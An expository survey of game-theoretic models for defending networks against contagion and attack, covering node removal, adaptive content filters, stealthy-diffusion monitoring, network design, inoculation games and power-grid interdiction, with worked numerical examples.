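A defender who removes a node loses the node's useful work. *Removing Malicious Nodes from Networks* (Yu, 2018) includes this loss in the defender's objective. Because detection is imperfect, the defender will remove some harmless nodes, which hurts both those nodes and the harmless neighbours who wanted to communicate with them. With this loss in the objective, choosing the best nodes to remove is NP-hard. The method also needs an accurate probability that each combination of nodes is malicious. *Distributionally Robust Removal of Malicious Nodes from Networks* (Yu and Vorobeychik, 2019) drops this requirement and looks for removals that still work well when the probabilities are only estimates.

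Instead of removing nodes, a defender can protect them partially. In *Network Prebunking Problem*, a warning multiplies a user's chance of believing a false story by 1 − ε, where ε depends on the user. Users who see through the story pass on a correction instead. Because the correction spreads as easily as the story, warnings have diminishing returns, unlike removals. The model fixes ε in advance, so a warning's effect on a given user doesn't depend on what the story says. But a filter that inspects content, such as a spam filter or a check on the prompts that reach an AI agent, gives the attacker a reason to change the content.

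### Why a filter's miss rate is not fixed

In one example, the network is a star with a centre and nine leaves. Each message has an alarm score between 0 and 1, which is also its probability of passing along any link. Every node has a detector that stops the node from passing on messages that score above a threshold. Past malicious messages all scored 0.9, and the scores of harmless ones are uniformly distributed between 0 and 0.5. The attacker starts at the centre, knows the threshold, and can lower a message's score by rewriting it.

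| Threshold at every node | Past attacks missed | Harmless messages blocked | Expected infections after rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| no detectors | all | none | 9.1 |
| 0.8 | none | none | 8.2 |
| 0.5 | none | none | 5.5 |
| 0.4 | none | 20% | 4.6 |

A threshold of 0.8 reduces the damage by only a tenth, because the attacker can write a message that scores exactly 0.8. On past data, this threshold looks as good as one of 0.5, since both catch every attack and block nothing harmless. Removing the centre would limit the damage to one node whatever the message said, but would also cut off all harmless traffic.

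Only the centre's detector matters for the worst case here. If the centre keeps a threshold of 0.4 and the leaves let everything through, the attacker still gets at most 4.6 nodes. Harmless messages that score above 0.4 can then at least travel from a leaf to the centre. A defender can therefore gain by using different thresholds at different nodes.

In the removal game, the seeder chooses only the seeds S. Against detectors with settings Θ, the attacker also chooses the content z, and the defender solves

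$$\min_\Theta\ \max_{S,\,z}\ \text{spread}\big(S\mid p(z,\Theta)\big),$$

plus a cost for blocked harmless messages. The edge probabilities p are no longer given. They depend on how contagious the content is and on which detectors let it pass, and both depend on what the attacker writes.

This also undermines the usual argument for several layers of detection. If two detectors each miss 10 per cent of malicious messages independently, only 1 per cent get past both. If the detectors are identical, the second catches nothing that the first missed, and an attacker who finds one message that gets through can use it everywhere.

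*Optimal Personalized Filtering Against Spear-Phishing Attacks* (Laszka, Vorobeychik and Koutsoukos, 2015) models an email-filtering version of this game without a cascade. Attackers choose which employees to target based on the damage each could cause and the chance that a malicious email is delivered and opened. The defender anticipates this choice when setting each user's filtering threshold. On two real datasets, these thresholds led to lower losses than thresholds chosen without considering the attacker's response.

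### Detectors on a social network

*Adversarial Classification on Social Networks* (Yu, Vorobeychik and Alfeld, 2018) also models the cascade. The defender configures a detector at each node, and the attacker sees these settings before choosing a starting node and the content to spread.

A list of numerical features x describes each message. The time a message takes to cross an edge e is random and depends on x through a weight vector w_e. The probability that it crosses within time t is

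$$1-e^{-t^2\,(w_e\cdot x)/2}.$$

If w_e · x is 1, the message crosses edge e within one unit of time with probability 39 per cent. If the attacker rewrites the message so that w_e · x is 2, the probability rises to 63 per cent. The spread σ(i, Θ, x) is the expected number of people that a message x reaches from node i before a deadline T, given the detector settings Θ. If the detector at a node flags the message, the message spreads no further from that node.

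The defender has a set D⁻ of harmless messages and a set D⁺ of malicious ones, and maximises

$$U_d=\mu\sum_{x\in D^-}\sum_{i\in V}\sigma(i,\Theta,x)\;-\;(1-\mu)\sum_{x\in D^+}\sigma(s_x,\Theta,z_x).$$

The first sum is the reach of harmless messages, which may start at any node. The second is the reach of malicious messages, where s_x is the attacker's starting node and z_x is the rewritten version of x. The weight μ sets how heavily false alarms count, and it needs to be chosen carefully because the formula counts each harmless message once for every possible starting node. On a 64-node network with μ = 1/2, a harmless message therefore counts 64 times as much as a malicious one with the same average reach.

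For each malicious message x, the attacker solves

$$\max_{i,z}\ \sigma(i,\Theta,z)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \lVert z-x\rVert\le\epsilon\ \text{ and no detector in the network flags } z.$$

The limit ε is there because rewriting takes effort or weakens the message. If no version satisfies both conditions, the attacker sends the original. The attacker's problem is nested inside the defender's, as in the other Stackelberg games. The penalty for false alarms makes the game non-zero-sum. The tie-breaking rule still makes no difference, because the attacker's choice affects only the second sum, where the defender's loss is proportional to the attacker's gain.

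### Making the two-level problem solvable

The spread has no simple formula, and the attacker can choose from infinitely many messages. Yu and colleagues therefore first assume that the defender knows the attacker's starting node. They can then fix the tree of routes along which the message would travel and replace the attacker's true payoff with a sum that is linear in z. The sum adds up the values w_e · z over the tree's edges, with more weight on edges near the start.

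Also replacing the yes-or-no detection conditions with smooth ones makes the attacker's problem convex, so a set of equations, the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions, describes its solution exactly. Substituting these equations for the inner maximisation leaves a single problem for the defender. The equations also determine how the attacker's best message shifts when a threshold changes slightly, so the defender can improve the thresholds in small steps that account for the attacker's response.

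The algorithm first computes one set of thresholds for each possible starting node, assuming the attack begins there. In the last step, it lets the attacker choose the best node and message against each set, and keeps the set with the best result for the defender. This is a heuristic without a guarantee. Because each set is designed for an attack on one particular node, the algorithm may never consider a compromise that protects moderately well against several.

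### How much varying the thresholds helped

The experiments used 4,601 emails from a public spam dataset and random networks of 64 nodes, some with large hubs (Barabási–Albert) and some small-world (Watts–Strogatz). Every node used the same logistic regression classifier, which scores each email between 0 and 1, and the defender could vary only the threshold at each node.

Yu and colleagues compared their method with three others. The first used a threshold of 0.5 at every node. The second did the same but repeatedly retrained the classifier on the attacker's rewritten emails. The third chose the best threshold for one node and left the rest unchanged. Their method did best in almost every test, except at the smallest rewriting limit, where the attacker could hardly change anything. Its lead was largest when the attacker could rewrite the most, especially on networks with hubs. Adjusting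 a single threshold came second overall and often beat retraining, which suggests that a detector's position matters a great deal.

The comparison leaves out a uniform threshold tuned to the defender's objective. Both uniform methods kept the threshold at 0.5, so part of the gain may come from choosing better thresholds rather than from letting them differ. In the star example, lowering a uniform threshold from 0.8 to 0.5 already removes much of the damage.

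A bigger concern is the rule that the attacker must get past every detector in the network, even those it could trigger with little loss. Suppose that in the star the attacker can lower the score by at most 0.3, from 0.9 to 0.6. The defender sets the threshold to 0.1 at one leaf and 0.8 everywhere else. No rewritten message gets past the strict leaf, so the modelled attacker sends the original, which the detector at its starting node stops. A real attacker would ignore the strict leaf, start at the centre with a message that scores 0.8, and infect 8.2 nodes on average. Yu and colleagues don't report whether their optimised thresholds benefit from this rule. If the thresholds do, the defence would be weaker in practice than in the tests.

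### Watching for an attack

A monitor lets all legitimate traffic through because it blocks nothing, but it helps only if it detects the attack while the defender can still respond. This gives the attacker a reason to limit the spread. *Monitoring Stealthy Diffusion* (Haghtalab, Laszka and colleagues, 2015) contrasts the Code Red worm, which revealed itself at once by defacing the websites it infected, with Stuxnet, which had to reach Iranian uranium-enrichment equipment before anyone noticed it.

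In this game, the defender places k monitors, the attacker infects one node from a set of possible starting points, and the infection spreads at random. The defender wins if the infection reaches a monitor before it reaches a particular target. If the attacker could use several seeds, an extra one might bring the infection to the target sooner, but might also bring it to a monitor. Adding a seed can therefore lower the attacker's payoff, so the cutting planes of Tanınmış and Sinnl cannot be used.

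If the starting point is random with known probabilities, monitors have diminishing returns, and greedy placement gives the defender at least 1 − 1/e of the best possible chance of winning, minus a small error. No efficient method can guarantee more unless P = NP. Against an attacker who sees the monitors first, no efficient method can guarantee any positive fraction of the optimum, because one uncovered starting point may guarantee the attacker a win, and finding a few monitors that cover every starting point is a hard covering problem.

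Extra monitors help, but the number needed is sometimes very large. Suppose there are 100 possible starting points and the defender wants to match the best placement of five monitors. About 23 monitors are enough if the infection always spreads along every edge, but if it spreads at random, the method with a proven guarantee may need about 1,150 to get within 10 per cent.

Simple methods did much better in experiments than this suggests. On random networks of 100 nodes, with ten possible starting points and ten possible monitor locations, greedy placement was close to optimal even against an attacker who saw the monitors. Haghtalab and colleagues note that greedy placement can fail badly on other networks. Most of their theoretical results also hold if a monitor takes time to notice an infection.

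### Hiding the monitors

The defender can also keep the monitors secret. *Towards Robust Monitoring of Stealthy Diffusion* (Tang, 2018) studies a zero-sum game in which the defender draws the monitors from a mixed strategy and the attacker knows only the probabilities. An attack succeeds if it reaches α nodes and no monitor detects it before it reaches β nodes. Usually β is smaller than α because the defender needs time to react.

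Suppose the network is the two separate ten-node stars from the earlier example of hidden removals, infection always passes along a link, α is 10 and β is 3. A monitor at the centre of a star detects any attack on that star by the second infection. An attacker who can see a single monitor always succeeds by seeding the other star, but succeeds only half the time if the defender hides the monitor at a centre chosen by a coin toss.

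Tang lets the attacker choose up to c₁ seeds and also change the transmission probabilities on up to c₂ edges, each within a given interval. For instance, the attacker might promise people a reward for forwarding an infected file. Only the ends of each interval matter, so there are finitely many attacks to consider. With everything else fixed, the defender's chance of success is an average of its chance if the edge transmits and its chance if it doesn't, weighted by the edge's probability. It is therefore linear in that probability, and its minimum lies at one end of the interval.

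A double oracle solves the game. Computing the exact chance of success for even one set of monitors and one attack is #P-hard, so Tang estimates it by sampling. Finding the defender's best response is NP-hard, but greedy selection comes within a factor of 1 − 1/e. For fixed c₁ and c₂, the attacker's best response takes polynomial time, since there are at most about |V|^c₁(2|E|)^c₂ possible attacks. If the number of seeds can grow with the network, the attacker's problem is NP-hard too.

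If the attacker's oracle is exact, the final mixed strategy achieves at least 1 − 1/e of the optimal chance of success. Randomising restores a guarantee that a defender with visible monitors cannot get, because each response has to do well only on average over the attacker's options. But like the earlier guarantee for saved nodes, this one limits the damage only weakly when the optimal defence is good.

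The experiment used a file-sharing network of 8,114 nodes and 26,013 edges, with up to 30 seeds and 50 altered edges. The bound on the number of attacks is then around 10³⁵³. Tang doesn't explain how the attacker's oracle searched them, and the guarantee holds only if the search is exact. As expected, the defender did better with more monitors, more time to detect the attack, or an attacker who needed a larger outbreak. The results include no comparison with another way of placing monitors.

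The journal version, *Toward Robust Monitoring of Malicious Outbreaks* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2022), lets the attacker choose only seeds in the basic game. An extension brings back the intervals to represent uncertainty about the edge probabilities. Planning for the worst values protects the defender whether the attacker chooses the probabilities or the defender is uncertain about them. Content filters are harder to analyse this way because rewriting a message changes all the edge probabilities at once, so the attacker can't push each one to its worst value separately.

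## Network design and defence by many owners

The models so far assume a single defender and a network whose links are already in place. A company building a new computer network can also choose its links, which make the network useful but let infections spread. On the internet, each owner decides how much to spend on protecting their own machines, although an infection can spread from one owner's machines to another's.

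### Choosing the links

In *Attack, defence, and contagion in networks* (Goyal and Vigier, 2014), the defender designs the network as well as protecting it. The defender's payoff is the value of the connections between surviving nodes, rather than the number of survivors. A connected group of x surviving nodes is worth f(x), which grows more than proportionally with x. For example, if f(x) = x², each member gains one unit for every node in its group, including itself.

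The defender moves first, choosing the links and dividing d units of defence among the nodes. The attacker sees both choices and places a units of attack. It captures every undefended node it attacks, along with every node it can reach from there without passing a defended one. The attack units then move on to defended nodes and fight for them. If a_i units of attack meet d_i units of defence at node i, the attack succeeds with probability

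$$\frac{a_i^{\gamma}}{a_i^{\gamma}+d_i^{\gamma}},\qquad \gamma>0.$$

The loser's units disappear and the winner keeps its own, so an attacker who wins can use the same units against the next defended node.

Dziubiński, Goyal and Vigier (2015), in *Conflict and Networks*, illustrate the game with 12 nodes and four units on each side. Suppose f(x) = x² and γ = 1, and the defender builds a star with all four units on its centre. The attacker does best by placing one unit on each of four leaves. These units capture the undefended leaves, then attack the centre together. The centre holds with probability 1/2, which leaves 8 connected nodes worth 64. Otherwise the attacker takes everything, so the defender's expected value is 32.

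The defender could instead build two linked hubs, each with five leaves and two units of defence. The attacker can take two leaves of each hub, and both hubs then face an even fight. With probability 1/4 both hold, and the surviving network is worth 64. With probability 1/2 exactly one falls, and the winning units attack the other hub. That hub holds half the time, leaving 4 nodes worth 16. The average is 64/4 + 16/4 = 20. The table adds two more designs, one without the link between the hubs and one without any links.

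| Design | Value before the attack | Average value after it | Chance of losing everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| star, four units on the centre | 144 | 32 | 1/2 |
| two linked hubs, two units on each | 144 | 20 | 1/2 |
| two separate stars, two units on each centre | 72 | 16 | 1/4 |
| no links and no defence | 12 | 8 | 0 |

The star has the highest average value, but nothing survives if its centre falls. A defender who mainly fears total loss may prefer two separate stars, which halve that risk but also halve the average value. Linking the two hubs cancels this advantage, because the attacker can win at one and move on to the other. If connections had no value, the defender would cut every link and lose only four nodes.

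Goyal and Vigier prove that, once the number of nodes is large enough, a star with all the defence at its centre is optimal among connected networks, or close to it. This holds for any γ, but the proof assumes that the attacker's resources are a whole multiple of the defender's. How close the star comes depends on f. If the value roughly doubles with each extra node, losing even one node removes about half the value, and the star is the only optimal design. With f(x) = x², losing a few nodes hardly changes the value of a large network, and the theorem guarantees only that the star comes within an arbitrarily small fraction of the optimum. Under other conditions, several hubs or separate components can be better.

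Here the hub is the best place to put the defence, because the leaves can infect one another only through it. Hubs are also why such networks are considered fragile, since removing a few of them breaks the network apart.

A defender with no defence units can limit the spread of an attack only by splitting the network. According to *Robust Networks*, an early version of the model, the components should be equal in size, and smaller when the attacker has more units. Suppose there are 12 nodes and a component of x nodes is worth f(x) = x². Against one attack unit, two components of six are best and leave a value of 36. Against two units, four components of three are best and leave 18. In the same draft, a dense network with widely spread defence works better than a star when both budgets are large relative to the network. A successful attack there can't spread to a node with at least one unit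 of defence, so a defender with enough units can keep many links without the usual risk of attacks spreading through them.

The advice to cut links in an undefended network depends on contagion. Dziubiński and colleagues also describe a game in which an attacker removes up to k nodes, nothing spreads, and the defender wants the remaining nodes to stay connected. Links and perfect protection both cost money. With 12 nodes and k = 3, the defender can build a star with 11 links and protect its centre, or use 24 links and protect nothing. The denser network is cheaper if protecting a node costs more than 13 links. Without contagion, then, a defender who can't afford protection should add links.

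Many defenders who cannot rebuild a whole network can still add to it. Oruganti, Naghizadeh and Ahmed (2023), in *The Impact of Network Design Interventions on the Security of Interdependent Systems*, compare the effects of adding safeguards, backup components or new functions to an industrial or automotive system. Their attacker follows one path from an entry point to a target, so the model has no branching cascade. They find that strengthening internal components can work better than defending only the perimeter.

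### Owners who protect only themselves

*Inoculation Strategies for Victims of Viruses* (Aspnes, Chang and Yampolskiy, 2005) defines an inoculation game in which each of n owners either pays C for perfect antivirus software or risks a loss of L. A virus then starts at a random node. If that node is unprotected, the virus infects it and every other node it can reach without passing through a protected one.

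Consider an unprotected owner in a connected group of k unprotected nodes. The virus infects this owner if it starts anywhere in the group, which has probability k/n, so the expected loss is Lk/n. Paying for protection is worthwhile if C is smaller than this, or equivalently if

$$k>t,\qquad t=\frac{Cn}{L}.$$

The choices are therefore a Nash equilibrium if no group of unprotected nodes is larger than t and every protected owner would be in a group of at least t nodes after giving up protection. If owners who can gain by switching do so one at a time, they reach an equilibrium after at most 2n switches.

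A planner would minimise everyone's total cost. If the set I of owners buys protection and the unprotected groups have sizes k₁, k₂ and so on, this cost is

$$C|I|+\frac{L}{n}\sum_g k_g^2.$$

Protecting one more node in a group of size k reduces the sum of squares by at least k² − (k − 1)² = 2k − 1, so protection is worth its price C whenever k is greater than (t + 1)/2. The largest group the planner allows is therefore about half the size of the largest that selfish owners accept.

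Total costs can differ by far more than a factor of two. Suppose 100 owners form a star, infection costs each of them 100, and protection costs 101. Nobody buys protection, because it costs more than certain infection, and the virus infects all 100 nodes for a total cost of 10,000. If the centre's owner bought protection, the virus could infect at most one leaf, and the total cost would be 101 plus an average loss of 99, or 200. Selfish choices therefore cost 50 times as much as the best plan. A subsidy of just over 1 to the centre's owner would prevent this.

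At a price of 99, the best plan becomes an equilibrium, with a total cost of 198. In another equilibrium, one leaf's owner buys protection and the other 99 owners do not, for a total cost of 9,900. The price of anarchy, which is the ratio of the worst equilibrium's cost to the best plan's cost, is again 50. Aspnes and colleagues prove that this ratio can grow in proportion to the number of nodes, n. Finding the best plan is NP-hard, but they give an efficient method for finding a plan whose cost is within a factor of order (log n)² of the optimum.

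Some owners may also be malicious. *When Selfish Meets Evil* finds that their presence can raise the total cost, or lower it if the other owners are very risk-averse.

### Underinvestment against random attacks

In *Network security and contagion* (Acemoglu, Malekian and Ozdaglar, 2016), each owner i chooses the probability q_i that their node is immune, at a cost c(q_i) that rises more and more steeply. An infection starts at a random node and spreads along every link unless an immune node stops it. Each owner receives a payoff of 1, before costs, if their node stays healthy.

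Let R_i be the probability that the infection reaches node i. It depends only on what the other owners do, and node i becomes infected with probability (1 − q_i)R_i. A selfish owner therefore buys protection up to the point where the marginal cost equals R_i. A planner also counts the infections that node i would pass on:

$$\text{selfish: } c'(q_i)=R_i,\qquad \text{planner: } c'(q_i)=R_i+\sum_{j\ne i}(1-q_j)Q_{ji}.$$

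Q_ji is the probability that the infection can reach node j only through node i, given that node i isn't immune. The extra sum is never negative, so if everyone else's choices are fixed, the selfish owner never buys more protection than the planner would choose for that owner.

In equilibrium, some owners may buy more protection than they would under the best plan, because others buy too little and leave them in more danger. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that every owner underinvests in the symmetric equilibrium of symmetric networks such as rings, and on any connected network if protection is expensive enough to keep investments small.

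With two linked owners and c′(q) = q/(2(1 − q)), the infection reaches each owner with probability 1 − q/2 if both choose q. Each owner sets marginal cost equal to this probability, which gives q = 2 − √2, or about 0.59. The planner also counts the risk to the other owner, which adds (1 − q)/2 and raises q to about 0.63.

The gap between what selfish owners buy and what a planner would choose is largest for gatekeepers, nodes that the infection must pass through to reach other parts of the network. In a ten-node star with very expensive protection, selfish owners all buy nearly the same small amount. The planner would have the centre buy about 9.1 times as much and each leaf about 1.9 times as much. Making the centre immune prevents an average of 9.1 infections, but its owner counts only the centre's own infection.

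### Overinvestment against strategic attackers

Acemoglu and colleagues then let the attacker see every node's protection and choose a probability of attacking each node. The attacker tries to infect as many nodes as possible, but faces a penalty that increases as it concentrates on fewer targets. The penalty represents the difficulty of learning exactly which nodes are weakest.

Without that cost, even two unconnected owners may have no stable choice of protection. If both buy the same amount, either can buy slightly more and send the attacker to the other. If one has more, that owner can save money by buying less while staying slightly ahead.

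With the cost, an owner's extra protection still stops infections from spreading, which helps the others. But it also makes the attacker more likely to choose someone else, which hurts them. If the second effect is stronger, owners buy too much protection because part of what they pay for only moves the attack. In an example with two linked owners and the same protection costs as before, Acemoglu and colleagues report that each chooses 0.66, compared with 0.63 under the best plan. (The attack cost printed in the paper implies about 0.72, and doubling it gives the reported figure. Owners overinvest in both cases.)

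Which effect is stronger depends on how precisely the attacker can aim. On networks where all nodes are interchangeable, owners always underinvest if precise targeting is expensive enough, since the attack is then close to random. They overinvest if precise targeting is cheap enough and the cost of protection meets a further condition.

In some tree networks, an owner at a junction buys less protection against a strategic attacker than against a random one. Leaving the junction more open makes distant small branches more attractive to the attacker, and an infection that starts far away is less likely to reach the junction.

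### Designing a network for selfish owners

A designer may control the links but not whether owners protect their nodes. Dziubiński and colleagues describe a model by Cerdeiro and co-authors in which the designer builds the network, the owners simultaneously choose whether to buy perfect protection, and an attacker then picks one node. The attack does nothing if that node is protected; otherwise it destroys the node and every node it can reach through unprotected nodes. Each surviving owner benefits more when its remaining connected group is larger.

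Suppose ten owners form a star, each survivor's benefit equals the size of its group, and protection costs 5 per owner. If only the centre pays for protection, the attacker destroys one leaf, and the other nine owners have a total benefit of 81, or 76 after the cost. But the owner of the targeted leaf would rather pay 5 and survive. The attacker then targets another leaf, whose owner does the same, until all ten have paid. Their total benefit is then 100 and their total cost 50, so their net benefit is 50, which is 26 less than when only the centre paid.

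This argument assumes that owners can predict the target. If the attacker picked one of the nine leaves at random, an unprotected leaf would have an expected benefit of 8. Buying protection would raise the benefit to 9 but cost 5, so the leaves would stay unprotected and the best outcome would be stable.

In the model of Cerdeiro and co-authors, the designer can reduce overprotection by splitting the network and accepting the loss of some nodes. Underprotection can arise on a ring, where universal protection can be an equilibrium, but so can no protection if surviving alone isn't worth the cost of protection. The designer can rule out the equilibrium with no protection only by choosing a network in which a single protected node can save a large part of the rest.

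Uncoordinated choices can also do damage without contagion. Dziubiński and Goyal (2017) find that leaving defence to individual nodes can greatly harm the network as a whole, and Dziubiński and colleagues report that in a game without contagion, owners can again protect too much or too little.

### When owners choose their links

Owners can also respond to the danger by cutting links. In an extension of their random-attack model, Acemoglu and colleagues let each owner drop existing links but not create new ones, and a link survives only if both owners keep it. An owner who stays healthy gains one unit per link. If protection is very expensive, an owner with E links in a connected group of C nodes, out of n in total, expects a payoff of about

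$$E\Big(1-\frac{C}{n}\Big).$$

For example, suppose two groups of five fully linked nodes are joined by a single link. The owner of a node at one end of it has five links, but any infection reaches all ten nodes, so the owner's payoff is about 0. The owner therefore drops the link between the groups, which leaves four links, halves the risk and raises the payoff to 2. This also protects the other group. Dropping a link inside a group would be pointless, because the infection could still arrive through the other links.

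Trajanovski, Kuipers and colleagues study owners who build a network from scratch and whose costs come from links, infection and poor connections. The equilibrium networks are trees. They can be close to the best possible design, but the worst equilibrium can be much more costly.

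## Attacks that trigger cascading blackouts

An owner who drops a link stops any infection that would have arrived through it, but losing a line in a power grid can cause other lines to fail. The lost line's electricity shifts to other lines, and any that overload disconnect too, shifting their load onto the lines that remain. A few outages can grow into a blackout this way. Much of the mathematical work on deliberate grid attacks omits this cascade and instead calculates how much demand the grid can still serve after its operator adjusts to the damage.

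### The attacker and the operator

Salmeron, Wood and Baldick (2004), in *Analysis of Electric Grid Security Under Terrorist Threat*, study a two-level game. The attacker disables components such as lines and substations within a budget. The operator then changes the output of the generators and, if necessary, cuts off some customers, which engineers call load shedding. If a is the attack and y the operator's plan, the game is

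$$\max_{a}\ \min_{y\in Y(a)}\ c(y),$$

where c(y) is the cost of generation plus a much larger penalty for unserved demand. Y(a) is the set of plans that are physically possible after the attack.

The operator of an oil pipeline can decide how much to send along each route. A grid operator can't, because power divides itself among the available lines according to physical laws. The usual simplification of these laws is the direct-current (DC) power-flow model. Bienstock and Verma (2009), in *The N-k Problem in Power Grids*, give its constraints in essentially this form:

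$$\sum_{j}f_{ij}-\sum_{j}f_{ji}=P_i-D_i\ \text{ for every node } i,$$

$$\theta_i-\theta_j=x_{ij}f_{ij},\qquad |f_{ij}|\le u_{ij}\ \text{ for every working line from } i \text{ to } j,$$

$$P_i^{\min}\le P_i\le P_i^{\max},\qquad 0\le D_i\le D_i^{\text{nom}}.$$

Here f_ij is the power that flows from i to j. At each node, the outflow minus the inflow must equal generation P_i minus the demand served, D_i. The phase angle θ_i is the timing of the alternating current at node i. The flow on a line equals the difference in phase angle between its two ends divided by its reactance x_ij. The flow must stay within the line's limit u_ij, each running generator must stay within its range, and no customer receives more than the nominal demand.

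Despite its name, the DC power flow model describes grids that carry alternating current. The flow on an AC line depends on the sine of the difference between the voltage angles at its two ends. The model replaces the sine with the difference itself, which is accurate when the angles are nearly equal but may not be after a severe attack. Bienstock and Verma acknowledge this but keep the linear model because the exact equations are much harder to optimise over.

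Once generation and demand are fixed and in balance, a connected grid has only one possible flow, which does not depend on the line limits. Suppose a power station supplies a city with 90 megawatts (MW) over three lines with equal reactance. Each line carries 30 MW, which is within the limits of 35 MW for line A, 40 for B and 50 for C. If the attacker removes A, the limits of B and C still add up to 90 MW, but the two lines carry equal shares, so the operator can send only 80 MW without overloading B and sheds the other 10. If the attacker removes B or C instead, A's limit allows only 70 MW, and the operator sheds 20.

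Salmeron and colleagues tested their model on a standard benchmark grid with a demand of 2,850 MW. They used a heuristic that estimates each component's value from the power it carries, attacks the most valuable combination, and re-estimates the values after the operator responds. With a moderate budget, the most damaging attack they reported cut off 1,373 MW, or 48 per cent of demand. Another attack cut off only 1,258 MW at first but left more energy undelivered in total, because the damaged equipment took longer to repair. They then searched for the attack that would leave the most energy undelivered before repairs were complete, and the worst they found had a shortfall of 557,712 megawatt-hours. Making the two substations in that attack invulnerable reduced the worst shortfall they could find by about half, to 272,160 megawatt-hours.

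The heuristic can't rule out a worse attack than the one it finds. A sequel, *Worst-Case Interdiction Analysis of Large-Scale Electric Power Grids* (Salmeron, Wood and Baldick, 2009), replaces it with a decomposition method. This method finds the worst attack on large grids if an assumption holds, but the paper checks that assumption only empirically.

### Hardening the grid first

Protecting whatever the worst attack hits is an obvious defence, but it can waste much of the budget. Brown, Carlyle and colleagues (2006), in *Defending Critical Infrastructure*, add an earlier stage in which the defender chooses a set h of components to harden, so that attacks on them have no effect:

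$$\min_h\ \max_a\ \min_{y\in Y(a,h)}\ c(y).$$

This is a defender-attacker-defender model. It has the same three stages as the multilevel critical node game, but its last stage is a linear program, which makes it easier to solve in principle.

Brown and colleagues solved the model for a benchmark grid with 48 nodes and 69 lines, where the defender could harden eight lines and the attacker could cut four. The table gives the cost per hour, valuing each megawatt-hour of unserved demand at $1,000.

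| Defence | Cost per hour after the worst attack |
|---|---|
| none | $915,023 |
| the four lines in the worst attack, plus the best four others | $538,192 |
| the best eight lines | $421,028 |

Of the four lines in the original worst attack, the best defence hardened only two. The attacker then left the other two alone, because cutting them was worthwhile only in combination with the hardened lines.

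A ranked list of assets to protect has a similar weakness, because the best set of n assets and the best set of n + 1 may not overlap. The same is true when choosing which nodes to remove to limit an infection. On an 11-node path where infection always spreads, the best single node to remove is the middle one, but the best pair is the fourth and eighth.

### Column-and-constraint generation

In 2006, Brown and colleagues could not yet solve the three-stage model for full-scale grids. Their method adds one inequality to the defender's program for each attack it finds, much like the cuts for seed denial. Each inequality gives only an optimistic estimate of the savings from hardening each line.

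Column-and-constraint generation replaces this estimate with the operator's actual problem. For each attack aˡ found so far, the defender's program contains a separate copy yˡ of the operator's variables (the new columns) and of the power-flow constraints:

$$\min_{h,\,\eta,\,y^1,\dots,y^L}\ \eta\quad\text{subject to}\quad \eta\ge c(y^l),\quad y^l\in Y(a^l,h)\ \text{ for } l=1,\dots,L,$$

together with the hardening budget. In copy l, the limit on line e becomes u_e(1 − aˡ_e(1 − h_e)), which is zero if the attack hits the line and the defender has not hardened it. Since aˡ is already known, this expression is linear in h. The program also has to switch off the phase-angle equation for every line that is out of service.

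As in constraint generation, the solution gives a lower bound on the damage. The best attack against the chosen h gives an upper bound, and the method adds that attack to the list. To find it, the method replaces the operator's linear program with its dual and combines the dual with the attacker's maximisation into a single problem.

Suppose the defender of the three-line grid can harden two lines and the attacker can cut one.

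| Attacks on the list | Defender hardens | Lower bound | Best attack | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | B | 0 | C | 20 |
| B, C | B and C | 0 | A | 10 |
| A, B, C | B and C | 10 | A | 10 |

The bounds meet at 10 MW, so hardening B and C is optimal.

In *Optimal power grid protection through a defender–attacker–defender model*, Yuan, Zhao and Zeng (2014) applied this method to a benchmark grid and found optimal defences much faster than the earlier exact algorithm did. *An Improved Defender-Attacker-Defender Model for Transmission Line Defense Considering Offensive Resource Uncertainties* extends the method to a defender who is unsure of the attacker's resources and tests it on grids of up to 57 nodes. By 2026, researchers were also using the method to plan for extreme weather that damages power lines and their control systems together.

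### Why these models contain no cascade

The constraint |f_ij| ≤ u_ij rules out a cascade in all these models. The operator must find a plan that overloads no line, so no line trips (disconnects automatically to prevent damage). The operator sees the whole attack, rebalances the grid once, and finishes before anything else can fail.

Suppose instead that the operator of the three-line grid reacts too late. After the attacker removes line A, lines B and C carry 45 MW each. B trips because its limit is 40 MW. C then carries all 90 MW, above its limit of 50 MW, and trips as well.

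| Line removed | Load shed if the operator acts in time | Trips in round 1 | Trips in round 2 | Load lost in the cascade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 MW | B | C | 90 MW |
| B | 20 MW | A | C | 90 MW |
| C | 20 MW | A and B | none | 90 MW |

The previously optimal defence of hardening B and C against attack no longer helps, because the attacker still removes A and the overload trips the other two.

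Salmeron and colleagues state that they ignore cascading outages. Their model measures the loss after the operator has reconnected equipment that tripped without being damaged. In the example, B and C are undamaged, so the operator can bring them back and serve 80 MW until A is repaired. If the repair takes 72 hours, as Salmeron and colleagues assume for a line, the lasting loss of 10 MW adds up to 720 megawatt-hours. If restoring B and C takes six hours, the cascade adds another 480 megawatt-hours. The models therefore capture part of the damage, and sometimes the larger part.

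### Overloads round by round

A cascade model drops the requirement that flows stay within their limits and uses the limits to decide which lines trip. Let E₀ be the set of lines that survive the attack, and let f_e(E) be the flow on line e when only the lines in E are working. Then

$$E_{t+1}=\{\,e\in E_t:\ |f_e(E_t)|\le u_e\,\}.$$

In each round, the model calculates the flows and removes the overloaded lines. It stops when no lines are overloaded. If the removals split the grid into islands, the model also has to balance generation and demand within each island.

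Simulating the cascade makes the defender's problem harder, because the last stage is no longer a linear program and so has no dual to merge with the attacker's problem. *Power grid defense against malicious cascading failure* (2014) studies a game in which an attacker tries to start a cascade that leaves as many customers as possible without electricity, and a defender has the resources to harden only some of the stations.

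### Why the guarantees for infections do not carry over

In the infection models, each newly infected node has an infected neighbour, and an extra seed never reduces the spread. For independent cascade and linear threshold, extra seeds also have diminishing returns. Overload cascades can lack all three properties.

The next failure can be far from the last one. Suppose each line in the example is a chain of shorter lines. If the attacker cuts a link of chain A beside the power station, the next link to trip is the weakest one in chain B, which may be beside the city. A defender who protects only the area around the first failure, as many firefighter strategies do, would leave that link unprotected.

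A larger attack can also do less damage. Suppose 20 of the 90 MW continue from the city to a town over a further line T. Removing A alone causes a total blackout. Removing both A and T blacks out only the town, because cutting T reduces demand on the power station to 70 MW, just as if the operator had shed the town's load. B and C then carry 35 MW each, and neither trips.

Losing a line can let the grid deliver more power, even when the operator rebalances perfectly. If A's limit were only 10 MW, the three lines together could deliver 30 MW, because each would carry an equal share. Without A, the other two could deliver 80 MW. Brown and colleagues note that an attack can benefit the system in this way by removing a constraint on phase angles. Bienstock and Verma construct a small grid in which a single outage pushes the demand served below a set minimum, but no pair of outages does.

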